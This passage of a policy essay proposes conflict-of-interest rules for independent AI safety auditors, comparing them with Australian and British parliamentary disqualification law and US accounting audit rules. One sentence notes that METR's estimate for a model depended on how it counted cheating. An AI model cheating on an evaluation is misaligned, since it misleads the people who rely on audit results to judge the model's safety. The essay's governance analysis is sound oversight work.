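| Between proposal and fieldwork | May join after any cooling-off period, if they had no part in the proposal | Leaves the team; a colleague reviews the tests they chose |
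| During fieldwork | Too late for work already under way; may join later work after any cooling-off period | Leaves the team; colleagues repeat tests that depended on their judgment |
| Between fieldwork and publication | Too late for this audit | Leaves the team; somebody else checks the draft and redactions |
| After publication | No effect on the report | The report stands, but the person may not return to correct it |

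The last row follows from *Re Nash*. Suppose an evaluator joins the developer, and a year later someone finds a serious error in the published audit. The new job does not invalidate work the evaluator did before the offer, but correcting the report is new work on the same audit, and the evaluator now has a tie. This is much less harsh than the result for Hughes, who lost a seat that nobody could give back to her, because the audit firm can ask someone else to make the correction.

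These dates fit continuous audits less well. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when a model changes materially, with automated monitoring between deeper reviews. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. The simplest solution is to give each report its own dates and treat anyone who stays on the monitoring team as still doing fieldwork.

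### Cooling-off periods in accounting

Section 44(iv) has no cooling-off period. An 1897 draft would have barred members from taking an office of profit for six months after leaving Parliament, but the drafters removed the restriction, according to Twomey. A public servant can therefore resign the day before nominating, and a member can support the government in a close vote and take a government post after leaving. Allowing people to resign just before nominating is tolerable in a large parliament, but a similar allowance is less tolerable on a small audit team.

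American accounting rules are a better guide. Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's senior executives used to work for the firm and took any part in auditing the company during the year before the current audit began. The rule covers the chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer and anyone in an equivalent position.

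The SEC, which regulates American listed companies, extended this to anyone who takes a job overseeing the company's financial reporting. It also changed how to count the year, so that a former auditor has to sit out one complete annual audit, measured from one of the company's annual filings to the next. In the SEC's example, someone who last worked on the audit on 24 March 2003 could not start at the company until 11 March 2005, almost two years later. Someone who worked on the same audit until 5 April 2004 could start that day too, after about 11 months.

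Although this looks arbitrary, it gives everyone on the team the same date and means the firm completes a full audit without the person who left. AI developers in Illinois will have yearly audits too, so a rule-maker could count the same way.

Section 206 deals mainly with the problems that arise after an auditor goes to work for the client. A finance chief who used to work on the audit knows its methods, and former colleagues may find it hard to challenge a friend. AI evaluators could face the same difficulty if their old team leader became the developer's head of safety.

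But an AI rule should not copy section 206's penalty, which disqualifies the audit firm. A developer could then get rid of a demanding firm by hiring one of its senior staff. The risk is limited in accounting because the rule covers only a few finance jobs. Staff at AI audit firms also move into ordinary research jobs, so an equivalent rule would have to cover many more posts, which would make the tactic much easier. It would be safer to bar the developer from hiring the individual for a time and leave the firm eligible.

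Under Section 203, an accounting firm may not audit a company if the lead partner, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on that company's audits in each of the previous five fiscal years. The rest of the team can stay. Congress also considered requiring whole firms to rotate, but only ordered a study.

Rotating individuals suits AI auditing better than rotating firms, because the firm keeps its knowledge of the developer and only two people have to change. But five years is a long time in AI. The same limit would let someone who led a developer's first Illinois audit in 2028 keep leading its audits through 2032. Three years would be a reasonable compromise, if the firm has a second person who can lead.

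### Whether auditors favour future employers

An evaluator who wants a job at the developer has a reason to avoid annoying it. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, the hope of a reward from the client made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. But the groups were small, and a good job is worth far more than a laboratory bonus, so the experiments do not settle whether the hope of a job matters.

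The same experiments give better support for a waiting period before the audit, because a former employee might keep the kind of bias the agents acquired by working for one side. But the agents gave their valuations soon after advising their clients, so the results cannot show how long the bias would have lasted.

On this evidence, the case for making auditors wait before they work for a developer they have audited rests mainly on incentives, as did the New South Wales committee's objection to the judgeship Robert Owen hoped for. A cooling-off period weakens the incentive to write a lenient report because the developer cannot reward the auditor with a job straight away. Some incentive remains, since the developer can wait a year and then hire the auditor.

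### Waiting periods proposed for AI auditors

California considered a fairly strict rule and then dropped most of it. An earlier text of AB 1405, in ETO AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. This ban had to override a state law that generally protects people's freedom to change jobs. The earlier text also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months.

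The marked-up digest from CalMatters shows that lawmakers struck out both bans. Under the enacted law, auditors can accept a job with the company the day after they finish the audit. The narrower 12-month rule that remains for former employees addresses people checking their own work, but it doesn't cover someone who spent ten years in another part of the company and still has most of their friends there.

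Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods in both directions but do not set a length. Desai points out that the voluntary accord the White House released on 29 September 2026 asks developers to use outside assessors but does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts. Her firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but her description of the gap seems fair. She recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, which would at least reveal recent jobs.

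A bar lasting one year before the audit and one year after it is a reasonable starting point. The bar before the audit should apply to everyone who has worked for the developer, whatever their old job, although a waiver could shorten it. The bar after the audit should apply only to the lead evaluator, the reviewer and anyone else who decides the conclusions.

The wait after the audit needs to be narrower because it affects recruitment. Someone who audits all four of the largest developers every year would have to stop auditing any one of them for a year before joining it. Many good engineers would refuse to become evaluators on those terms. The rule would particularly deter graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, whom Brundage and colleagues hope to train as auditors. They have the technical skills and could use the extra income, but many will want to work for a developer later.

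### Why ministers are exempt

Section 44(iv) exempts ministers because Australian ministers run government departments while sitting in Parliament, where other members can question them and vote the government out. Without the exemption, anyone who became a minister would have to leave Parliament. Britain once required new ministers to win their seats again, which gave voters a chance to accept the conflict knowingly. It relaxed the rule in 1919 and abolished it in 1926.

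Exemptions are easy to get wrong. Twomey recounts that the British government remade the office of President of the Board of Trade in 1909. In 1932, someone realised that this had disqualified everyone who had held the post since, and Parliament had to pass an Act to protect them. In 1929, Parliament had discovered that there were too many under-secretaries of state. The last of the seven to accept the job had lost their seat, but nobody could work out who that was, so Parliament excused them all.

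The model clause lets a developer's engineers answer questions, as ministers do. But this exemption should not go as far as the one for ministers, who can vote on whether their own government survives. Other members can outvote ministers in a parliament of hundreds, but on an audit team of four, an engineer from the developer would have a quarter of the votes and probably the best knowledge of the AI model. The engineer should be allowed to attend meetings and correct factual errors, but not to choose the tests or approve the conclusions.

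### Fourteen accidental disqualifications

The British rule caused the most trouble for ordinary MPs who held minor public posts. The first in a run of cases, in 1941, involved Arthur Jenkins, who chaired an appeals board for workers at the Royal Ordnance Factory. He lost his seat although he had turned down the small payment for each sitting, and Parliament passed an Act to restore him.

A committee that year recommended replacing the old law with a single statute naming the posts that members could hold, but Parliament did not act. In 1945, only a few weeks after a general election, John Forman and Jean Mann turned out to be ineligible because they sat on a tribunal for furnished-house rents in Scotland, which paid a "negligible amount". Parliament validated their elections, partly because new ones would have been expensive and might well have produced the same result.

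James Harrison, Stanley Awbery and Freda Corbet needed rescuing from disqualification soon afterwards because they held posts on appeals tribunals. In 1949 John Hynd and John Robertson needed the same help because they sat on the General Medical Council. Six more cases followed in 1954 and 1955, including those of Christopher Holland-Martin, a local director of the Bank of New Zealand in London, and Charles Howell, a member of some national insurance panels. Twomey's account of the period names fourteen members in all.

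Parliament restored or validated the seats of thirteen MPs. The exception was Charles Beattie, the unpaid tribunal member, who had gained his seat because his opponent was disqualified. The House had dealt with three other cases shortly before he was nominated. The committee accepted that he had acted in good faith and protected him from penalties, but thought he should have checked his own appointments.

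Nothing in these cases suggests that a payment from a tribunal had changed anyone's vote. The general phrase "office of profit" covered many people whom Parliament did not want to exclude, and they could not reliably tell beforehand that it covered them. The House of Commons Disqualification Act 1957 replaced the phrase with a list of disqualifying offices and let the House disregard a disqualification once the member had given up the post.

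Michael Winstanley benefited from this in 1974. He had been a part-time doctor at a Royal Ordnance Factory, which was on the list. After he resigned, the House voted to ignore the disqualification and he kept his seat. Jenkins had needed an Act of Parliament in similar circumstances. Parliament kept the House's power to ignore a disqualification when it re-enacted the law in 1975. Australia's Parliament cannot do the same, because its rule is in the Constitution.

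### How scarce AI auditors are

The British could tolerate mistakes because many other people wanted to sit in the House of Commons. AI auditing has far fewer candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred specialist staff. BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed AB 1405 partly because it considered AI auditing immature.

The shortage is a weaker argument against a bar if the bar covers only a person's former employer. Suppose there are 300 qualified people, and 60 of them left one of four developers in the past year, 15 from each. (These figures are invented, apart from the rough size of the total.) A bar limited to the former employer would remove 15 people from each developer's audit and leave 285. A bar covering work for anyone in the industry would remove all 60 from every audit.

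But people with different specialities cannot replace each other, so exceptions are most useful when few people can do a test. Perhaps only six of the 300 can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If two of them recently left the developer and the other four are busy, the bar would prevent the test.

To deal with the shortage, the FRONTIER Act bill would not require very large developers to hire an IVO until a year after the government first licensed one with room for a client. The Government Accountability Office would also monitor market capacity, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. These are sensible precautions, but a single available IVO would start that year for every very large developer. The EU's Code of Practice is worse, because it lets a developer skip external testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. When evaluators are scarce, relaxing the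 rule for one person is better than going without the audit.

### Lists, general tests and waivers

A list of disqualifying ties tells people in advance whether they are barred, but developers can create new ties that the list doesn't cover. A general test, such as California's ban on relationships likely to impair independence, can cover new arrangements, but the British cases show that people can badly misjudge what a general phrase means. A published waiver lets a regulator excuse someone the list bars, and lets readers judge whether the decision is justified.

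In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the board that oversees auditors exempt an audit firm from the ban on selling other services to a client. The board must decide case by case, and the exemption must serve the public interest and be consistent with protecting investors. The SEC can review the exemption. The SEC's emergency exception to the cooling-off rule instead depends on a decision by the audited company's own audit committee. That would be a poor model for AI, because the developer's directors would decide whether its auditor was independent enough.

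A regulator should therefore grant the waivers and publish each one before the person starts work. The notice should describe the person's tie to the developer, the task, the search for someone else, and the colleague who will check the results. Following the British example, the regulator should never grant a waiver to someone who has a current job with the developer or a right to return to one. Someone who has left with no right to return can ask for a shorter wait. Each waiver should expire when the audit ends, so that an emergency measure does not become permanent.

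The list should apply to the lead evaluator, with no waivers, because this person influences every part of the report and is usually easier to replace than a narrow specialist. The FRONTIER Act bill would also require the lead auditor to sign the results, which would make clear who held the role. The draft's reviewer should follow the same rule, as in section 203, because a second opinion from someone with the same conflict is worth little.

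Waivers are most appropriate for specialists. For example, someone who left the developer four months ago might be allowed to run one biological test while a colleague chooses the questions and interprets the answers. Brundage and colleagues would allow recent employees similar roles, but they want auditors to justify and prominently disclose any departure from the usual safeguards.

The SEC excuses people who spent ten hours or less on an audit, but hours are a poor measure of influence in AI evaluation. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, and someone could make such a decision in an afternoon. An exemption for minor helpers should therefore depend on the task. It could cover people who set up computers or format data, but not those who decide what counts as a pass.

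The general test should apply to everyone on the team, to cover ties that the list does not mention. For example, it could exclude a professor whose laboratory would close without the developer's computing credits. Because the test is vague, evaluators should be able to ask the regulator for a ruling before they start. Someone who asks and gets a wrong answer deserves more sympathy than Beattie, who had plenty of warning and did not check.

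## Finding breaches and deciding what follows

Lists, tests and waivers work only if the regulator knows about an evaluator's ties to the developer. Dishonest evaluators will hide their ties, and careless ones may not notice them. Australia has had the same problem with section 44 for more than a century. For most of that time it relied on candidates to check their own eligibility, and on rivals, voters and politicians to catch those who did not.

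### How Australia enforces section 44

Candidates for the federal Parliament declare when they nominate that they are eligible. Electoral officials do not have to check whether this is true, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Senators*, so an ineligible person can stand and win.

A voter or a losing candidate can then challenge the result by petition, as Ian Sykes did after the Wills by-election. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Disputed elections and returns*, the petitioner must pay a $500 deposit and file within 40 days of the return of the writ, the document that formally reports the result. The member keeps the seat until the court decides, and nobody can appeal its decision. The court has received petitions about House of Representatives seats on 50 occasions and has declared six elections void.

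The short deadline spares Parliament long doubts about who is entitled to sit, but it also protects anyone who can hide a disqualifying tie for about six weeks.

After that, only politicians can start a challenge. Either house can vote at any time to refer a member's eligibility to the court, but the majority may not want to lose a colleague. In 1996 Jeannie Ferris, who had just won a Senate seat, took a paid job with a parliamentary secretary before the election had formally ended. The Senate agreed to refer her case, but only after her term had begun. She resigned before the referral took effect, and her state's parliament appointed her to fill the vacancy. A second attempt to refer her failed, apparently for lack of support. *Senators* says the court would probably have disqualified her, and doubts that resigning cured the problem.

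The Constitution also gave citizens a reason to look for breaches. Under section 46, anyone could sue a disqualified member for £100 for each day the member sat. (Twomey notes that a British Act of 1707 had set the penalty at £500.) Blackshield (2018), in *"Exclusive Cognisance" and Cognitive Dissonance*, points out that several people could apparently each claim the full amount. A member who sat for 60 days might have owed £6,000 to every person who sued.

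Parliament reduced the penalty in 1975, while Senator Webster's eligibility was in doubt. A disqualified member now owes a total of $200 for the days before the claim and $200 for each day they sit after it, and only one person can collect.

### Alley v Gillespie

Peter Alley, who lost the seat of Lyne to David Gillespie in 2016, sued for this penalty in July 2017. According to the High Court of Australia's *Alley v Gillespie* (2018), he alleged that Gillespie had a financial interest in a lease between Australia Post and a company in which Gillespie held shares. A petition after the election would have seemed pointless, because the narrow reading of section 44(v) in *Re Webster* still applied. By the time *Re Day* replaced that reading in April 2017, the 40 days for filing a petition were long over.

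The judges never considered the lease. They held unanimously that a court hearing a claim for the penalty cannot decide whether the member is disqualified. The Constitution gives that question to the member's own house, and Parliament has also allowed the Court of Disputed Returns to decide it. The High Court therefore suspended Alley's claim until either the house or the Court of Disputed Returns decided the question.

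A citizen can still collect the penalty after a separate finding of ineligibility, but can no longer use a claim for the penalty to establish the breach. In 2019 the High Court ordered Malcolm Roberts, whom it had disqualified from the Senate in 2017, to pay $6,000 to a blogger who had sued him.

Blackshield argues that this defeats the purpose of the 1975 law. Kep Enderby, then Attorney-General, told Parliament that citizens needed a way to test a disqualification when politicians would not. Otherwise, the public might suspect something "not very different from a conspiracy". Blackshield accepts that the constitutional text partly supports the court. He also thinks Alley would have lost anyway, because Australia Post is legally separate from the public service.

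Blackshield's objection seems right as a matter of policy. If a member's tie is discovered in the seventh week, the member is safe as long as most of the house prefers not to ask about it. An outsider with evidence about an AI evaluator should be able to start a case without the agreement of the developer, the audit firm or a minister.

### The eligibility crisis of 2017–18

In June 2017 John Cameron, a barrister in Perth, asked the New Zealand government to search its register of citizens. He learned that Scott Ludlam, an Australian senator born in New Zealand, was still a citizen there. Ludlam resigned on 14 July, a year after the election, and other politicians began to look into their family histories. Over the following year, fifteen members of Parliament, including Ludlam, resigned or were disqualified by the High Court, mostly over foreign citizenship.

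Foreign governments could have confirmed many of these citizenships at any time, and Ludlam had held his since birth. Breaches lasted because nobody had the job of comparing the list of members with the foreign records. Similarly, an evaluator could be on a developer's payroll for years if nobody outside the company searched it.

Some of the members had not known they were foreign citizens. The High Court held that this made no difference, because section 44 depends on a person's status, not their knowledge. The bar on evaluators should work the same way. An evaluator who has forgotten about a right to return to the developer will still have a reason to please the developer once reminded of that right. Knowledge should matter when a regulator decides the separate question of whether to punish the evaluator.

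### The checks Parliament added

In August 2017, some senators from outside the main parties proposed an inquiry into every senator's citizenship. The Senate refused, partly because an inquiry would have made senators prove their innocence. In November, after more cases had emerged, it required each senator to declare any foreign citizenship, past or present, and where their parents and grandparents were born. The Senate could punish knowingly false statements as contempt. The House of Representatives set up a similar register.

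The declarations quickly exposed new cases. After their publication in December, Parliament referred Senator Katy Gallagher and David Feeney, a member of the House, to the High Court. Feeney resigned before the hearing, and the court disqualified Gallagher in May 2018. This is good evidence for compulsory declarations, since months of intense publicity had not brought either case to court.

At the time of a by-election in July 2018, candidates did not yet have to publish anything about their eligibility. Rebekha Sharkie released a letter from the American consulate but refused to release her eligibility checklist, according to The New Daily's *Super Saturday byelection candidates reveal eligibility* (2018). Parliament later made the checklist a compulsory part of nomination. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Candidate eligibility* explains that the commission can reject an incomplete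 form and refers suspected false answers to the police, but still cannot decide whether anyone is eligible. The commission publishes the forms until the deadline for petitions.

*How to be a discriminating voter* (Gans 2019) reports that the commission published about 10,000 pages on 1,514 candidates at the 2019 election. Some forms were illegible. Others mentioned foreign ancestors but barely explained why the candidate had not inherited their citizenship. Several candidates wrote that they did not know where one or both parents were born. Finding a breach would have taken a voter much patience and sometimes knowledge of Serbian or Lebanese law.

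Both houses also agreed in 2019 to refer members to the court only over facts those members had not disclosed. Anyone who sees a problem in a published checklist therefore has to petition within 40 days. A majority can set this restriction aside, but the idea is sensible because it rewards full disclosure by settling a candidate's position early.

The new checks missed Senator Small, who filled a Senate vacancy and resigned about 17 months later, in April 2022, after discovering that he was a New Zealand citizen. Australia still relies mainly on what politicians know and say about themselves.

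### Two declarations and a public register

A regulator of AI audits has an advantage over the Australian system, because the developer has records of whom it pays. The regulator can ask both the developer and the auditor about payments and compare their answers.

Each evaluator should first make a sworn declaration at the proposal stage, and again just before publication. It should cover paid ties to the developer in the previous year, shares in the developer, any job accepted there and any right to return to one, as well as the ties of the evaluator's household. The model clause does not bar someone just because the developer employs their wife, but the regulator needs to know about her job to apply the general test.

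Confidential contracts could easily defeat this declaration. Epoch AI's contract stopped it from naming OpenAI in public, and an evaluator with a similar contract might feel unable to name a client even to a regulator. The law should make a promise of secrecy unenforceable where it conflicts with the declaration. Family ties are harder to declare, because an evaluator may honestly not know what a brother or a father-in-law owns. Evaluators should have to state on the form what they did to find out, so that the regulator can distinguish ignorance from a refusal to look.

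The regulator should then send the team's names to the developer, which would search its payroll, share register, supplier accounts and grants for them. A senior officer would swear to the result. This is less intrusive than publishing the names of everyone the company has paid, and it would reveal any tie that only one side had forgotten or concealed.

A simple search of the developer's accounts for evaluators' names would not reveal a tie that both sides had agreed to hide. It would also miss money that reached an evaluator through a law firm, a recruitment agency or a relative's company, because the accounts would show a different name. The developer should therefore have to pass the evaluators' names to its affiliates and to any contractor that hires experts on its behalf. It should also search for the relatives and personal companies that each evaluator has declared.

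The third step is a public register listing each evaluator's role, ties and waivers. Australian candidates may remove private details from their documents before publication, and evaluators should likewise be able to withhold relatives' names and exact sums. The regulator should still see the unedited version, because otherwise an evaluator could remove the tie itself.

An audit should not satisfy any legal requirement until its entry in the register is complete. American accounting firms have to file a form listing who took part in each audit of a public company, and some do not. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2025) sanctioned Beckles & Co., which had filed no forms for nine audits until the board's staff contacted it.

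### Random checks and informants

The regulator also needs to check whether the declarations are true. It could choose audits at random and compare the declarations with the developer's payroll and share records, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a random selection of pollution readings. If the regulator checked one audit in ten each year, someone who hid the same tie for five years would have about a 41% chance of being checked at least once. There are only a few large developers, so the regulator could probably check every lead evaluator each year and choose randomly among the rest.

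Payroll and share records have the same weakness as the developer's declaration, because a payment to an evaluator's husband or to an unfamiliar company will not stand out. The regulator could require lead evaluators to identify the real owners of any company that pays them. It should not search relatives' bank accounts without a specific suspicion. Such searches would seriously intrude on people who never agreed to be auditors, and would probably discourage good evaluators.

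Informants are more likely to expose these payments, because somebody has to arrange them. An accountant at the developer may know that a research grant was really a reward for an auditor's husband. But the accountant has probably signed a confidentiality agreement and may fear dismissal. Existing law may not protect disclosures to private safety organisations, so informants should be able to report to a public body, and the law should protect anyone who does so in good faith. If a developer dismisses an informant soon afterwards, it should have to show that it had another reason.

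### Who may complain, and who decides

Anyone should be able to complain about an evaluator, including journalists and rival developers. Australia limits election petitions to voters, candidates and the electoral commission, and Gans warns that a petitioner may have to pay everyone's legal fees. Neither restriction suits AI audits, because an unsafe model could harm people anywhere and the person with the best evidence may have no money for lawyers.

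Some rivals will complain only to cause trouble. The regulator could require each complaint to name a specific tie and give some evidence for it, and could reject weak complaints within two weeks.

The body that hears the remaining cases has to decide quickly. The High Court took more than eight months to deal with Alley's claim, and it never decided whether Gillespie was eligible. A developer could replace the audited model in that time. A small panel, separate from the regulator's investigators, could aim to decide within 40 days, with an appeal to a court on questions of law.

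Confidential contracts could also stop the panel from finding breaches, unless it can demand them from the developer, the evaluator and any company in between. If one of them refuses, the panel should be allowed to assume that the contract would have shown a tie. The panel may still be unable to trace a payment made through a foreign company, so the evaluator who received it should have to explain it.

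The time limit for complaints should depend on disclosure, as it now largely does in Australia. If the register shows a tie, people should have 40 days from the date the entry appears to object. If someone concealed the tie, there should be no deadline while anyone still relies on the report.

### How the PCAOB inspects and punishes auditors

The PCAOB has done similar work in accounting for more than twenty years. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits at least 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the law requires a public report on each inspection. Inspectors examine only some of a firm's audits. They choose most of these by risk and a few at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement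 in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

Inspectors still find many breaches of the independence rules. CPA Practice Advisor reports that breaches "increased significantly" in the 2023 inspections, more than two decades after Congress tightened the rules. Closer inspection may explain part of the increase. Still, accounting firms have large compliance departments and long experience with the rules, so AI audit firms are likely to do worse at first.

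Inspections can lead to punishment. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions in 2025, of which 33 concerned the conduct of audits. Seven of those 33 involved alleged breaches of the rules on ethics and independence. Fines across the 33 cases totaled $17.6 million, with a median of $175,000 for firms and $29,000 for individuals. The PCAOB also revoked the registration of almost one in five of the firms in these cases, usually temporarily. Temporary bans on individuals lasted 2.8 years on average.

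One independence case concerned Jaslyn Sellers, an audit director at BF Borgers, which the SEC had shut down for fraud in 2024. Sellers had led the audit of a software company, NetSol Technologies, for a sixth year when the rotation rule allowed five, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions former BF Borgers partner*. The PCAOB also found that she had gathered too little evidence in two consecutive audits. An inspector can establish a breach of the rotation rule by counting the years, which is a good reason to write equally definite rules for AI evaluators.

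Undisclosed participants are harder to find. In December 2025 the PCAOB fined TPS Thayer $100,000 over five audits in which an unregistered Chinese firm had done more than a fifth of the work. Thayer's failures included not disclosing this firm's role on the required forms, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2025). An AI audit firm could likewise leave a subcontractor who works for the developer off the register, so the regulator should compare the register with timesheets and computer access logs, which show who did the work.

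### Whether AI auditing needs a similar body

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could punish auditors by revoking their accreditation. They hope a body outside government could adapt as quickly as private companies do.

The PCAOB's recent history shows how easily such a body can weaken. It completed 33 audit cases in 2025, 28 of them before its chair, Erica Williams, left in July. Those 28 accounted for over 98% of the year's fines in audit cases. Williams was forced out, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC has since cut the PCAOB's budget, which it controls, and replaced all but one of the board's members.

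Inspection results then improved sharply. In 2024 inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence for 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms, compared with 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the figure fell from 28% to 5%. The analysis on CLS Blue Sky Blog estimates the odds of such an overall fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that the inspectors had proposed.

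The next two firms by size, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34% and 33%. This fits either explanation, because the largest firms have both the most money to spend on better audits and the most political influence. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret.

The PCAOB has been more active lately. In November 2026 it revoked the registrations of 97 firms, its largest mass revocation, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). It also created five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Neither step shows much about how strictly it treats the four largest firms.

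A similar body for AI is still a good idea. An audit firm's clients cannot easily inspect its staff records, and the public cannot inspect them at all. There will also be few AI audits for some years, so the body could review every important one, whereas the PCAOB has to take a sample. The licensing official proposed in the FRONTIER Act could do some of this work, but would answer to a government that may want a quick release.

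The designers should avoid two of the PCAOB's weaknesses. A levy set by law would make it harder for an unfriendly government to cut the budget. Whenever the board overrules its inspectors, it should publish the original finding and its reasons for overruling them, with trade secrets removed. Readers could then judge whether audits had improved or the board had become more lenient.

The body's own staff also need a conflict rule. Many will come from developers or audit firms, because few other people have the skills. The analysis on CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that Congress ask whether PCAOB and SEC staff who once worked for the largest firms took no part in their former employers' reports. It would be awkward to bar an engineer from auditing a former employer and then let them review that employer's audit for the regulator.

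Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, among others, to fund public assessments of auditors until an official body exists. Developers should at most contribute to a common fund, because a developer that paid for these assessments directly could use them to discredit its strictest auditor.

### What to do with a tainted report

When a regulator finds a barred tie after publication, it can void the report, order a new audit or keep the report with a notice. In *Sykes v Cleary* the court voided the Wills by-election because it could not tell how people would have voted without Cleary. By contrast, the Senate's proceedings remain valid if a court later finds that a senator who took part was disqualified, according to the Parliament of Australia.

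These results are consistent. The voters of Wills could choose again. But by the time a court disqualifies a senator, people may have relied on the Senate's laws for years, and undoing those laws would harm people who had nothing to do with the breach.

A regulator could follow the same approach. An audit report would lose its force if the auditor's tie to the developer may have affected its conclusions, but decisions that other people made in good faith because of the report would remain valid. For example, a hospital's contract to buy the model should not be void, but the hospital should hear about the problem promptly because it may want to stop using the model.

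The comparison with past votes is limited because a model that passed a biased safety audit may still be running and dangerous. The regulator should therefore set a short deadline for the new audit, and be able to restrict the model in the meantime if the doubtful tests concerned serious harm. Until the new audit is complete, the developer should not be allowed to describe the model as audited.

Voiding every report with a fault would go too far, because a badly conducted audit can still reach the right answer. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* says that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The Center is an industry body with an interest in reassuring people, and some errors may not have surfaced yet. The by-elections after the eligibility crisis also changed little, as six of the seven members won their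 seats back and a candidate from the same party won the seventh.

The table sets out which remedy fits which breach.

| What the regulator finds | What should happen to the report |
|---|---|
| The lead evaluator or the reviewer had a barred tie, and the report favours the developer | Void it; a new team repeats the audit |
| A specialist had a barred tie, and colleagues can separate that person's tests from the rest | Repeat those tests; keep the rest with a notice |
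| Someone with a barred tie only formatted data or set up computers | Keep it with a notice |
| An evaluator had a barred tie, but the report is unfavourable to the developer | Keep it with a notice while a new team checks it |

The last row is meant to stop a developer from deliberately getting an unfavourable report voided. If any barred tie voided a report, a developer that expected a bad result could secretly pay one of the evaluators and later expose the payment. An unfavourable finding from someone paid by the developer is also more believable than a favourable one, though the person may have had a grievance.

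Whoever hid the tie should pay for the new audit. If the regulator caused the problem, perhaps by wrongly telling an evaluator that a tie was harmless, the public should pay. Australia has a precedent for this. A Mr McGrath had to contest a second election in 1920 because of official errors, and the House of Representatives agreed to compensate him, according to the Parliament of Australia.

### How large the penalty has to be

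Suppose an evaluator can gain $200,000 by hiding a tie and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. A $2 million penalty would cost the evaluator $200,000 on average, the same as the gain, so it would take a larger penalty to deter someone who weighs the odds. If better checks raise the chance of detection to one in two, any penalty above $400,000 is enough. In general, the penalty, including any repayment of the gain, must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection.

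By this measure, many existing penalties are far too low. The PCAOB's median fine for a firm in 2025 was $175,000, which would not offset a $200,000 gain even if detection were certain, and Australia's penalty is only $200.

A ban from auditing adds to what a breach costs the evaluator. If the evaluator earns $250,000 a year, a ban of 2.8 years could cost up to $700,000, which is enough to deter a breach when the chance of detection is one in two, but not when it is one in ten. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the evaluator would probably find other work. The developer might even offer it, so the regulator should stop the developer from hiring the evaluator during the ban.

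Few individuals could pay a $2 million fine, and the threat of one would frighten honest people who worry about making a mistake on a form. It is therefore better to spend money on payroll checks and protecting informants than to keep raising fines. The heaviest penalties should apply only to people who lied or deliberately avoided finding out. An evaluator who made an honest mistake should leave the audit and correct the register.

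The developer needs a separate penalty, because it may have much more at stake than the evaluator. If a favourable report lets it release a model three months earlier, and the model earns $100 million a month, the gain is $300 million. Even with a one-in-two chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million to deter the developer. A fixed fine that could ruin an evaluator would hardly matter to such a company, so the developer's fine should depend on what it gained from the report.
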